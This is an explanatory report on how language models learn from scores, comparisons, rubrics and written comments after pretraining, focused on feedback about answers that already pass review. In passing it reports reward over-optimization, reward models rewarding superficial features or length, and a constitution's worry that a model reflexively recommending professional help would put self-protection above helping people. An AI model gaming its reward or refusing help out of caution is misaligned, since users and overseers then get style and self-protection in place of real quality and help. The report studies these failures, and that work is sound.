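# Useful Natural-Language Feedback on AI Behavior That Is Already Acceptable

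## What counts as feedback on acceptable behavior?

Feedback on a language model's behavior is information about the quality of its outputs that people or other models provide to improve later ones. It can be a number, a choice between two answers, or a comment in ordinary language. Feedback is familiar as a way to correct mistakes, as when a reviewer marks down an answer that gets a date wrong or insults someone. In feedback on acceptable behavior, someone comments on an answer that has already passed review, perhaps to suggest an improvement or explain why it was right. Whether such comments are worth the time depends on how models learn from feedback and on what "acceptable" covers.

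### How a language model learns after pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a document but is poor at answering a question and then stopping. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pretraining, names George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain and unrelated calendar facts, like a badly copied web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

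This further training is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The training data doesn't include slightly worse answers for comparison, or explanations of why someone would prefer the good ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely. An automatic check can score answers to a math problem or a piece of code, but no such check exists for a condolence note, so developers use human judgment instead. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The two answers and the annotator's choice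 form a preference pair.

People cannot read every answer the model writes during training, so a reward model stands in for them. This is a second model whose job is to score outputs. Developers either train it on preference pairs or simply prompt a capable model to do the grading. In the usual trained version, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

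P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

When two answers have equal scores, annotators are predicted to prefer each with a 50% chance; a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the annotators' choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the scores are used to update the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no new answers during training.

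Lambert stresses that preference training is contrastive, meaning the model learns from the difference between a better response and a worse one, including what to avoid. The reward is only a proxy for what people want. If the model is optimized too hard against it, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimization. Developers usually limit this by penalizing the model for moving too far from where it started. A reward model can still reward the wrong thing, and length is a well-known example.

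### Criteria and comments

*JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge the quality of answers, describes preference pairs and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where answers can't be checked automatically. A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an output, and it can be specific to a single prompt. A constitution is broader, because it states the principles a model is meant to follow whatever the prompt. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat a constitution as a distribution P(R) over possible grading criteria before the prompt is known, and a rubric as a draw from P(R|x), the distribution given the prompt x. For example, a general principle of honesty might become the criterion "states the maximum daily dose" when the prompt is a question about a painkiller.

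Developers can use a constitution in training in several ways. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has Claude use its constitution to write conversations where the principles might matter, responses that follow them, and rankings of possible responses. Later models train on all of these. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it writes primarily for people, while Anthropic writes its constitution primarily for the model.

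Comments include critiques, revisions and rationales. A critique is a written assessment of one output's strengths, faults or both. A revision is the output rewritten in response to a critique or a principle. A rationale is the written reason an annotator or model gives for a score or choice, while a critique can be given without either.

The same words can have very different effects depending on when the model receives them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback in words, gives the example of a message telling a model that step 3 has an error and that it should divide by 2, not 4. If the model receives the message while working, the message redirects that answer without changing the model's weights. In training, a comment can change the weights and so affect every later answer. But developers often compress the comment first,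 as when a judgment that response A beats response B "because it addresses the edge case" becomes a preference pair and the reason is lost. At the other end of the survey's spectrum, the training data keep the prompt, the critique of a first answer, and the revised answer.

### Three meanings of "acceptable"

In one sense, an output is acceptable if it breaks no rule. Both companies keep a short list of things their models must never do, whatever the user asks. By this measure, current models' outputs are almost always acceptable in ordinary use. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of outputs from GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, would not violate its harassment policy, or roughly one violation in 2,100 outputs. To make this estimate, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labeled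 the results automatically. Harassment is one of several categories, and OpenAI expects more errors on prompts chosen for their difficulty.

Acceptable behavior requires more than breaking no rule, though. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer begins on the plan, while the violating answer begins with ethical questions that the user ought to consider first. The second answer contains nothing dangerous and would pass a harassment filter, but it fails OpenAI's standard because the user did not ask for a moral lecture.

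An output can also be acceptable in the sense that it meets everything the developer has written down about how the model should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures this, using 596 short test conversations, each with its own small rubric, that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. A grading model reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, gives a score from 1 to 7, and writes a rationale. It does this five times, and the output passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the older GPT-4o. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests come up.

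One of their test cases shows that a response can pass without being good. A developer has set up a bot that must always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three romantic ones to choose from. Under the rubric, a response complies only if it outputs a single haiku and nothing else, so a dull haiku would comply as well as a lovely one.

Some standards don't draw such a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) reserve fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters and otherwise prefer judgment, because they think rules can't cover every situation. They discuss someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not deceive the person, so it shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out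 that hindsight gives a clarity nobody had at the time. Many answers would fit that guidance, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about which ones do. Standards also change. OpenAI usually aims the Model Spec at behavior up to three months ahead of what its models currently do, so an answer that passes in spring may not pass in autumn.

The most demanding sense of "acceptable" is that the output could not reasonably be improved. Any text can be reworded forever, so an improvement counts only if it makes a difference to somebody who relies on the answer. HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 realistic health conversations with a rubric for each, roughly shows how far a passing answer can be from this standard. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% on the version of the test that uses consensus criteria and 62.6% on the full test. A rubric can list more good things than a sensible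 answer has room for, so the missing 37 points do not mean that 37% of the answers were bad. Length alone does not close the gap either, since GPT-5.4's answers were almost a quarter longer than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, which had scored slightly higher, at 63.3%. OpenAI also notes that the new model is worse at asking for context when information may be missing, and this written remark is probably more useful than the scores to anyone trying to improve the model.

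These figures come from different sets of prompts, so the differences between them can't be measured precisely. Still, the claim that almost every output passes is clearly true of this model if passing means not harassing anyone, and much less true if it means following the whole Model Spec.

What a comment can add depends on which of these thresholds the answer has met. The tobacco sermon broke no safety rule but missed the standard, so a comment on it is ordinary correction. A competent grader would mark it down anyway, and the comment mostly helps by locating the fault. Once an answer meets the standard, it gets the same pass mark as a better answer, but a reviewer can still name an improvement or raise a consideration that the people who wrote the standard overlooked. If the answer could not reasonably be improved, any fault the reviewer names is a false alarm, and training on it may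 make the model worse. The reviewer can then only explain why the answer was right, in the hope that the reason will carry over to a case where the right answer looks different.

In the rest of this report, an output is acceptable if a reviewer applying the current standard would pass it, whether or not it could be better. This makes the reviewer's job awkward, because they can't tell from a pass alone whether there is anything left to improve.

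### An invented example

The following case is invented. A manager asks a model for help with a reference letter for Martin Deeks, a former accounts assistant who is applying for a similar job elsewhere. Deeks was good, the manager explains: four years at the firm, accurate, popular with clients, in charge of the month-end reports from the second year, patient with the two new colleagues he trained. He was also often late in the morning. The manager was sorry to see him go and would like the letter to be honest and to help him. The model writes:

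> To whom it may concern,
>
> Martin Deeks worked for me as an accounts assistant for four years. His work was accurate, and our clients liked dealing with him. In his second year he took over the month-end reports and was responsible for them until he left. He also trained two new colleagues and was patient with both. I was sorry to lose him, and I am glad to recommend him.
>
> Yours faithfully,

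Everything in the letter is true, its tone is kind, and it does not mention punctuality.

### What a comment would have to change

If developers train a model on a reviewer's comment about the letter, along with thousands of comments about other acceptable answers, the model's next reference letter will probably be different. The training may have changed what the model does in new cases, or only how its answers read.

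There are reasons to expect either narrow or broad effects from such feedback. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. OpenAI warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in different situations. Askell and colleagues, however, expect even narrow training to have broad effects, for better or worse. For example, they worry that a model that learns to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person, would come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping the person. They explain their rules partly for this reason, since they think unexplained rules generalize less well. These are a developer's working beliefs about its own models, and they need testing.

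Researchers could test whether the comments teach robust values or only style by training two copies of one model on the same acceptable answers, the first with the comments and the second without them. They would then give both copies tasks that look nothing like a reference letter but raise a similar problem, such as an advertisement for a used car with a known fault or a progress report on work that the model itself has left half finished. They would record which facts each copy includes and whether it asks the user anything before writing. If the copies make the same choices and differ only in warmth, length or layout, the comments have produced stylistic drift, a change in presentation with no gain in substance. If the first copy makes better choices, and keeps making them as the tasks get less like the training data, the comments have taught robust values, judged by what the model does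 rather than how well it talks about honesty. The grader should work from a bare list of the facts and actions in each answer, because a grader who reads the finished prose may reward the nicer writing.

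## Why do scores and comparisons teach little when almost every output passes?

Writing a comment takes longer than giving a score or picking the better of two answers, so developers need a reason to pay for comments. One reason is that scores and comparisons teach less as a model gets better. They depend on contrast, the difference in quality between the outputs that a training method compares, and that difference shrinks as the model improves.

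### When every answer gets the same score

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a grader scores them, and training compares each score with the group's average. The difference is the answer's advantage:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n),

where r_i is the reward for answer i and n is the number of answers. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

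Suppose the model writes eight reference letters for Martin Deeks, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If seven pass, the average is 0.875, so each passing letter has an advantage of +0.125 and the failing one −0.875. If all eight pass, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, even if one letter was much better than the others. Even when one letter fails, the model doesn't learn which of the seven passing letters is best, because they all get the same advantage.

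If each answer passes independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

The table gives this chance for groups of eight. It also gives the average information in a single pass/fail label, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The last row uses OpenAI's estimate of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking complies with its harassment policy.

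| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group of eight | Information in one label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 57% | 0.47 bits |
| 98% | 15% | 0.14 bits |
| 99.9534% | 0.4% | 0.006 bits |

At a 98% pass rate, a reviewer has to label about seven answers to get as much information as one label gives at 50%. Larger groups are more likely to contain both passing and failing answers, but for an even chance of that, the model would have to write 35 answers per prompt at 98%, and about 1,500 at the harassment rate.

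In practice, pass rates vary from prompt to prompt, which makes groups without a signal more common. A model that always passes on nine prompts out of ten and always fails on the tenth has an average pass rate of 90%, but never produces a group with both passes and failures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to 215,608 math problems that Llama-3.1-8B had tried 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, because all the answers would be right or all would be wrong. With groups of 64, 17% would still give no signal. In the paper's simulated training run, the share of groups without a signal rose toward 100% as the simulated model mastered its problems.

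Training on such groups can also hold a model back, because any penalty for moving away from the starting model remains when the advantages vanish. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that trained on 190 math problems a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates.

Grading errors also matter more when the pass rate is high. If a grader catches every bad answer but wrongly fails 2% of the good ones, only about 2% of its failing grades are mistaken when half of all answers are bad. When 2% of answers are bad, about half of its failing grades are mistaken, and training pushes the model away from good answers nearly as often as from bad ones.

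A finer score, such as one from 1 to 7, would break the ties. But the common version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which puts every group on the same scale. Eight letters with scores between 6.00 and 6.07 can therefore change the model as much as eight with scores between 1 and 7. This is useful if the small differences reflect quality, but if they reflect the grader's bias toward long sentences, the model learns to write long sentences.

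### Choosing between two good answers

Comparisons avoid ties by forcing a choice. The formula that reward models use to predict that choice is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the better answer leads by d in quality, but annotators have a style preference worth 0.4 points for the other one. The chance that they choose the better answer is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − 0.4)).

With a quality gap of 2.0, the better answer wins 83% of the time, compared with 88% if there were no bias. With a gap of 0.1, the same bias outweighs the difference in quality, and the better answer wins only 43% of the time.

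For example, one version of the Deeks letter might state that he took over the month-end reports in his second year, while another mentions "growing responsibility" in warmer prose. The first is slightly more useful to an employer. But if annotators like warmth, most of them will pick the second, and asking more annotators will make the wrong result look more certain.

The bias causes trouble even if the warmer letter is the better one in half the pairs. With a gap of 0.1, the better letter then wins 52% of the time and the warmer letter wins 60%. A reward model fitted to these labels would correctly learn that warmth predicts the annotators' choices better than quality does. With a gap of 2.0, the better letter would win 87% of the time and the warmer one 54%. These numbers are invented, and real annotators have more than one bias, but any fixed bias will matter more as the real differences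 get smaller.

### Rubrics built from excellent answers

One response is to make the grader better at telling good answers apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that this is where a grader's accuracy matters most. They start from a known result about training that rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the original model. The ideal outcome of such training gives answer y to prompt x the probability

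π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model, r is the score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Because the score is in the exponent, the top-scoring answers gain far more than the rest. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2, training multiplies the probability of a top answer, relative to a bottom one, by about 148.

Zhang and colleagues then assume that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the grader's errors change which answers get which scores but not the overall spread of scores. Under these assumptions, the errors affect where the model ends up but not how far it moves from its starting point. Suppose the grader reverses the order of the best tenth of answers and ranks everything else correctly. With enough training, the model settles on the answers with the highest scores, whose true quality is at the 90th percentile. If the grader reverses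 the best half, the model ends up at the median, no better on average than where it started. Reversing the worst half would do almost no harm.

By one calculation, a grader that ranks only the best 10% of outputs correctly brings the model close to the best possible result, if training moves the model a moderate distance from its starting point. The calculation assumes that there is one true ranking, which is more plausible for a medical diagnosis than for a condolence note.

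To improve the top of the ranking, their method first has GPT-4.1 write a rubric of yes/no criteria from the prompt alone, each weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1 then compares two strong answers and rewrites the criteria to capture what distinguishes them. In the repeated version, a pool of answers is scored with the current rubric, and GPT-4.1 compares the top two next.

In one example, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc after repeated pain near the eye. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnose a dangerous clot behind the eye, call it an emergency, and recommend antibiotics. Both score 18 out of 20 under the first rubric. GPT-4.1 detects that only one of them recommends urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and adds a criterion for it. With this and other changes, the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

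Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, with GRPO. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 checked answers against the criteria. The researchers varied which answers GPT-4.1 saw while refining the rubrics. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. For the win rates below, GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

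| Rubric | General prompts, win rate | Health, win rate | HealthBench score | Finance, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

Better answers led to better rubrics, which led to a better model. In longer runs, models trained with the first rubric or a single refinement peaked early and then declined, the usual sign of over-optimization. Models trained with the repeatedly refined, diverse rubrics declined much later.

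GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that disagreement between writer and judge wouldn't distort the comparison, but the win rates therefore partly measure how well the trained model learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are more reassuring because they rest on criteria written by experts. They also show a problem with ordinary preference training. When the researchers added pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers to a conventional reward model's training data, the health win rate rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score stayed at 0.30. They suspect that the reward model had picked up superficial features that appeal to an AI judge.

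Even the refined rubrics were not very good at ranking strong answers. On pairs written by Qwen3-8B, the first rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the rubrics from four great pairs agreed 49.2% of the time. Ties counted as errors, so scores below 50% don't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing, but each set still tied or misordered more than half the pairs. The diverse rubrics produced the better model but scored slightly lower here, at 47.9%, so accuracy on these pairs can't fully explain why that model was better.

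The improvement came from a written comparison of two good answers. But the model still received that feedback as a single number during training, and a model can learn to satisfy a rubric's criteria without getting better. The method also needs excellent answers to compare. Zhang and colleagues got theirs from models much stronger than the one they were training, which the developer of a leading model can't do.

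### Leaving out the groups that all pass

A simpler remedy is to train only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model keep answering new prompts until they had a full batch of such groups. They added this filter last, after four other changes to GRPO, and it raised their model's score on the AIME 2024 math competition from 42 to 50.

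Because of the filter, the model has to write more answers than training uses. At a 98% pass rate, only about one group in seven is usable. In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) measured the excess on a math model with a much lower pass rate. In an average run, the model wrote 8,256 answers so that training could use 3,840. They had a smaller model try the problems first to predict which ones would give mixed groups, which cut the number of answers by 10.6% with no change in average accuracy on their main test. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), on a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch because of the filter.

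It isn't clear that the filter always helps, either. In the experiments in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the model improved less with the filter than without it. Another limit, according to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), is that filtering concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. Applied to everyday requests, it would remove most of the prompts that the model already handles acceptably. The request for a reference letter would drop out of training, and the model would lose the chance to learn to write a better one.

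### Getting a signal from solved problems

Other researchers have tried to use the all-pass groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one method, RL-ZVP, which replaces the missing advantages with values based on the model's uncertainty at each token. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which mainly studies groups where every output fails, includes a comparison in which RL-ZVP performed close to the GRPO baseline.

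Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested a range of methods on problems that the model had solved eight times out of eight. They trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and averaged their scores over eight benchmarks. Plain GRPO raised the smaller model's average from 28.2 to 28.9 and the larger one's from 35.8 to 38.7. It probably helped because the model could still fail some of these problems. A problem that a model solves 90% of the time has a 43% chance of being solved eight times out of eight.

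The best method was to ask the model for deliberately wrong solutions and put two in each group of eight, which brought the scores to 31.5 and 41.2. Adding a reward model's score to the pass mark gave 29.6 and 40.2, and adding a score for the quality of the reasoning gave 30.0 and 38.2, slightly below plain GRPO on the larger model. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding all eight correct answers equally, by calculating the average as if the group contained two or three extra zeros. On the larger model this did worse than plain GRPO, and with two zeros the score fell to 32.9, below where the model had started. At least in this setting, rewarding all passing answers equally did not work as well as contrasting them with wrong ones.

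Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, looked for real failures instead. They had a small model answer each of 7,500 math problems 128 times and picked out the 2,147 it got wrong one to seven times. For each of these, they took one wrong answer, cut it off partway, and had the model continue from there, choosing the cut so that about half the continuations would reach the right answer. Ordinary training on these problems raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training from the cut-off wrong answers raised it to 44.5%, though the model also became a little more likely to abandon a correct line of reasoning.

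They compared this with using harder prompts. The same number of new problems, which the model solved about half the time, brought accuracy to 44.0%. Harder prompts clearly work when developers can find them, but Kim and colleagues warn that finding them takes more resources as models improve. Their own method has a similar limit because it needs a failure to start from, and the model solved 2,455 of the original problems in all 128 attempts.

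All of these experiments used math problems, where a program can check the answer. For the Deeks letter, a developer could easily ask for a bad version that invents a qualification or complains about his punctuality, but training against it would mostly discourage faults that the model doesn't have. A harder prompt, perhaps one where the manager asks the model to deny that Deeks was ever late, would test honesty properly and might well produce both passing and failing letters. Training on that prompt would teach the model about that situation, but might not change the ordinary letter.

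### Learning from the gap between weak answers

If contrast is what matters, the answers may not need to be very good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when it could already do as well as the better one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs in which the preferred answer came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as judge, raised the average to 63.0.

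The comparison was essential. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 63.9 before this training, on answers from weaker models. Its average fell to 56.1 when it was trained to imitate the preferred answers, but rose to 64.5 when it was trained to prefer them over worse ones.

The labels in the main experiment were also rather noisy. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and GPT-4o agreed only 80.5% of the time. They prove, for a simple statistical model, that learning can still succeed with noisy labels, because the errors of two imperfect teachers are usually largely unrelated to the learner's own errors and so don't reinforce them. A style bias that all annotators share is harder to overcome, since it pushes in the same direction every time.

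In another experiment, they trained a model that used about six bold section headings per answer to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It then used 81 per answer, making nearly every word a heading. When both answers had three headings, the number barely changed. The model had learned that more headings were better and went far beyond either example. If annotators consistently choose the warmer of two acceptable letters, later letters could likewise become much warmer than anyone wanted.

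Across 21 sets of pairs from the Qwen 2.5 models, performance also rose with the average difference in quality between the two answers, until that difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then leveled off. Two sets made the model worse than it was before training. In both, the preferred answers came from the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion. This fits the idea that comparing two very good answers teaches little. But both answers in those pairs were much better than what the trained model could write, and training made both less likely, so the model may instead have been learning to avoid good behavior.

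Delta learning offers an easy way to create contrast when a model's answers are already acceptable, by pairing each answer with one from a weaker model. Geng and colleagues tried a version of this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average score rose by 0.4 points. That gain is small, and it depends on the weaker model being worse in a way that matters. A weaker model's letter for Deeks might be clumsier or leave out the month-end reports. But if both models left out his lateness without asking the manager about it, the pair would not show whether they should have asked.

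## How does a written comment change a model?

A comment can point out something that both letters in a pair missed. Suppose a reviewer passes the Deeks letter and writes:

> Accurate, kind and honest. Before leaving out his lateness, though, ask the manager whether the new job has a fixed start time.

To train on this comment, a developer has to decide which tokens to make more or less likely. Researchers have tried the tokens of a rewritten letter, the original letter, and the comment. They have also used comments to train a reward model, which then scores letters as usual. Most of these experiments aimed to fix mistakes, and some of the methods can't use a comment on an answer that was already acceptable.

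### Training on a revision

The simplest method is to have the model revise its answer using the comment, then train it on the revision. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, did this with summaries of Reddit posts. The model wrote a summary, and the researchers wrote feedback on how to improve it. They then gave the model the post, the summary and the feedback, and asked it to write a better summary that incorporated the feedback. They used a scoring function to pick the revision that best matched the feedback, and fine-tuned the model to produce that revision from the post alone. This worked better than fine-tuning on the original summaries.

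In the follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), many annotators wrote the feedback, and they no longer had to suggest an improvement. Both studies included a control in which the model revised its summary without feedback. These unaided revisions were better in the follow-up than in the original. Revision alone can therefore improve an answer, and a developer who wants to know how much a comment contributed has to subtract that improvement.

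This method doesn't need a failed answer. After reading the comment about Deeks, the model might write the same letter and add a question for the manager. But the training example would contain only the manager's request and the new text, so nothing would mark the question as the improvement, and the model would learn to reproduce it like every other word. Geng and colleagues' experiments suggest that leaving out the comparison with the original matters, since their model learned from comparisons but not from imitation. The selection step is also a weak safeguard. It checks whether the revision follows the feedback, so if the comment is a false alarm, it may favor the worst revision.

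### Asking for answers that earn praise

Later methods keep the comment in the training example. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, place it before the request, and train the model to produce the answer that received it. Afterwards, a developer can put a favorable comment in front of a new request, and the model will write the kind of answer that tends to earn such a comment. In the ideal case, the probability of answer y to request x, given comment c, is

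π(y | x, c) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(c | x, y),

where π₀ is the original model and P(c | x, y) is the chance that a reviewer would write c about y.

Suppose 5% of the model's reference letters come with a question about something the manager left unclear. A reviewer praises the question in 80% of these cases and mistakenly gives the same praise to 1% of the other letters. If the developer asks the model for a letter that earns this praise, the share of letters that come with a question rises from 5% to 81%.

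The formula also shows that a comment is useful here only if it fits some passing answers better than others. If a reviewer would write generic praise such as "clear and helpful" about any passing letter, P(c | x, y) is the same for all of them, and asking for that comment changes nothing. The model also has to show the desired behavior at least occasionally, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Luo and colleagues hope that models can overcome this limit by combining comments, as an image generator can draw a banana surfing without having seen one.

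They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It answered each math problem eight times, and the researchers discarded problems where all the answers were right or all were wrong. They took one right and one wrong answer to each remaining problem, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on both. Training on these comments raised average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%. In a second stage, the researchers put praise in front of the problem, the model wrote new answers, GPT-5-nano commented on them, and training continued on the new pairs. Accuracy reached 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from GRPO, which used GPT-5-nano's scores.

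The first stage therefore excluded every problem that the model always solved. The second stage had no such filter, so its training included comments on reliably correct answers, but Luo and colleagues did not measure what those comments contributed.

The model learned to respond to the comments. On the MATH500 benchmark, it got 68.5% of problems right after a wholly positive comment and 17.1% after a wholly negative one. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of its answers contained code, compared with 22.7% after plain praise. But praise for concision made training unstable, because short answers received more of it and training on them made the next answers even shorter. The researchers fixed this by removing comments about length. Reviewers of acceptable answers may well write many such comments, since length is easy to remark on when nothing is wrong.

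Tayal and colleagues also worry that, with methods that keep the whole comment, the model may learn to follow critiques even when they are mistaken.

### Comparing the model with and without the comment

Self-distillation trains a model to produce without feedback what it would produce after reading feedback. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model first answers a request as usual. The same model, now called the self-teacher, then reads the request together with the feedback and computes how likely it would now be to write each token of its first answer. The self-teacher doesn't write anything new, so this step adds little computation to training.

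For request x, feedback f and answer y, the advantage of a possible token v at position t is

A_t(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) ],

where y_<t is the part of the answer before that position. The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, while SDPO calculates one for each of the 100 likeliest tokens at every position. The loss adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

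L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) ).

KL(p ‖ q), the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Training holds the self-teacher's probabilities fixed and moves the model's ordinary probabilities toward them.

For example, the model might begin its reply about Deeks with "To" 90% of the time and with "Before" (as in "Before I write this, does the new job…") 1% of the time. If the reviewer's comment changes these figures to 45% and 30%, the advantages are −0.69 for "To" and +3.4 for "Before". The probabilities of tokens in the middle of the letter, such as "four years", would hardly change, so the comment acts mainly on the point where the reply could have gone differently.

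Those numbers are invented, but the paper has a smaller, real example. In response to a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, Qwen3-8B wrote one that included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." Given that feedback, the self-teacher assigned lower probabilities to a few tokens at the end of the range and nearly the same probabilities to the rest.

The function was already a good answer to the request, so the comment was about acceptable output, but training on it could still do harm. Nothing in the request said to leave out n, and a model that learned to leave it out would get the next request of this kind wrong. Similarly, if the reviewer of the Deeks letter knew that the new job starts at seven and said so, training on that comment might teach the model to state start times it hasn't been given. The advice to ask the manager is safer because it relies only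 on information the model had when it wrote the letter.

#### Results from failed code

In the main experiment, the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests. Qwen3-8B trained on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a coding benchmark, with some tests held back for the final evaluation. SDPO raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO also matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token advantages into a single number per answer, the model did worse than with full SDPO but still better than with GRPO. Part of the benefit therefore came from the feedback itself and part from applying it token by token.

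The model has to be good enough to make use of feedback. On the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

The feedback could include a correct solution from another of the model's attempts at the same problem. In a shorter comparison, training reached 39.9% with only the error messages, 42.6% with only the model's own solutions, and 48.3% with both. Error messages alone were less useful than solutions alone, but adding them to the solutions raised the result by almost six points.

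Hübotter and colleagues also tried a modern form of training on revisions, in which the model imitated correct answers it had written after reading feedback. This method reached 42.7% and damaged unrelated abilities more than SDPO did. The model's score on a creative writing test fell from 13.7 to 8.9 with this method, and to 11.1 with SDPO.

#### When the answer passed

SDPO's standard prompt has no place for a comment on a successful answer. It shows the self-teacher the successful answer, labeled as the correct solution. A model usually assigns higher probability to an answer's tokens when that answer is already in its prompt, so training mostly pushes the model toward answers it already gives. Unlike GRPO, SDPO keeps training even on a group where every answer passes.

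When Hübotter and colleagues added the model's original attempt to the self-teacher's prompt, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. Average entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, fell from 0.38 to 0.23, which suggests that including the attempt could make the model's answers less varied. A developer could put a reviewer's comment in the prompt instead without changing the training loss, but the researchers did not test this.

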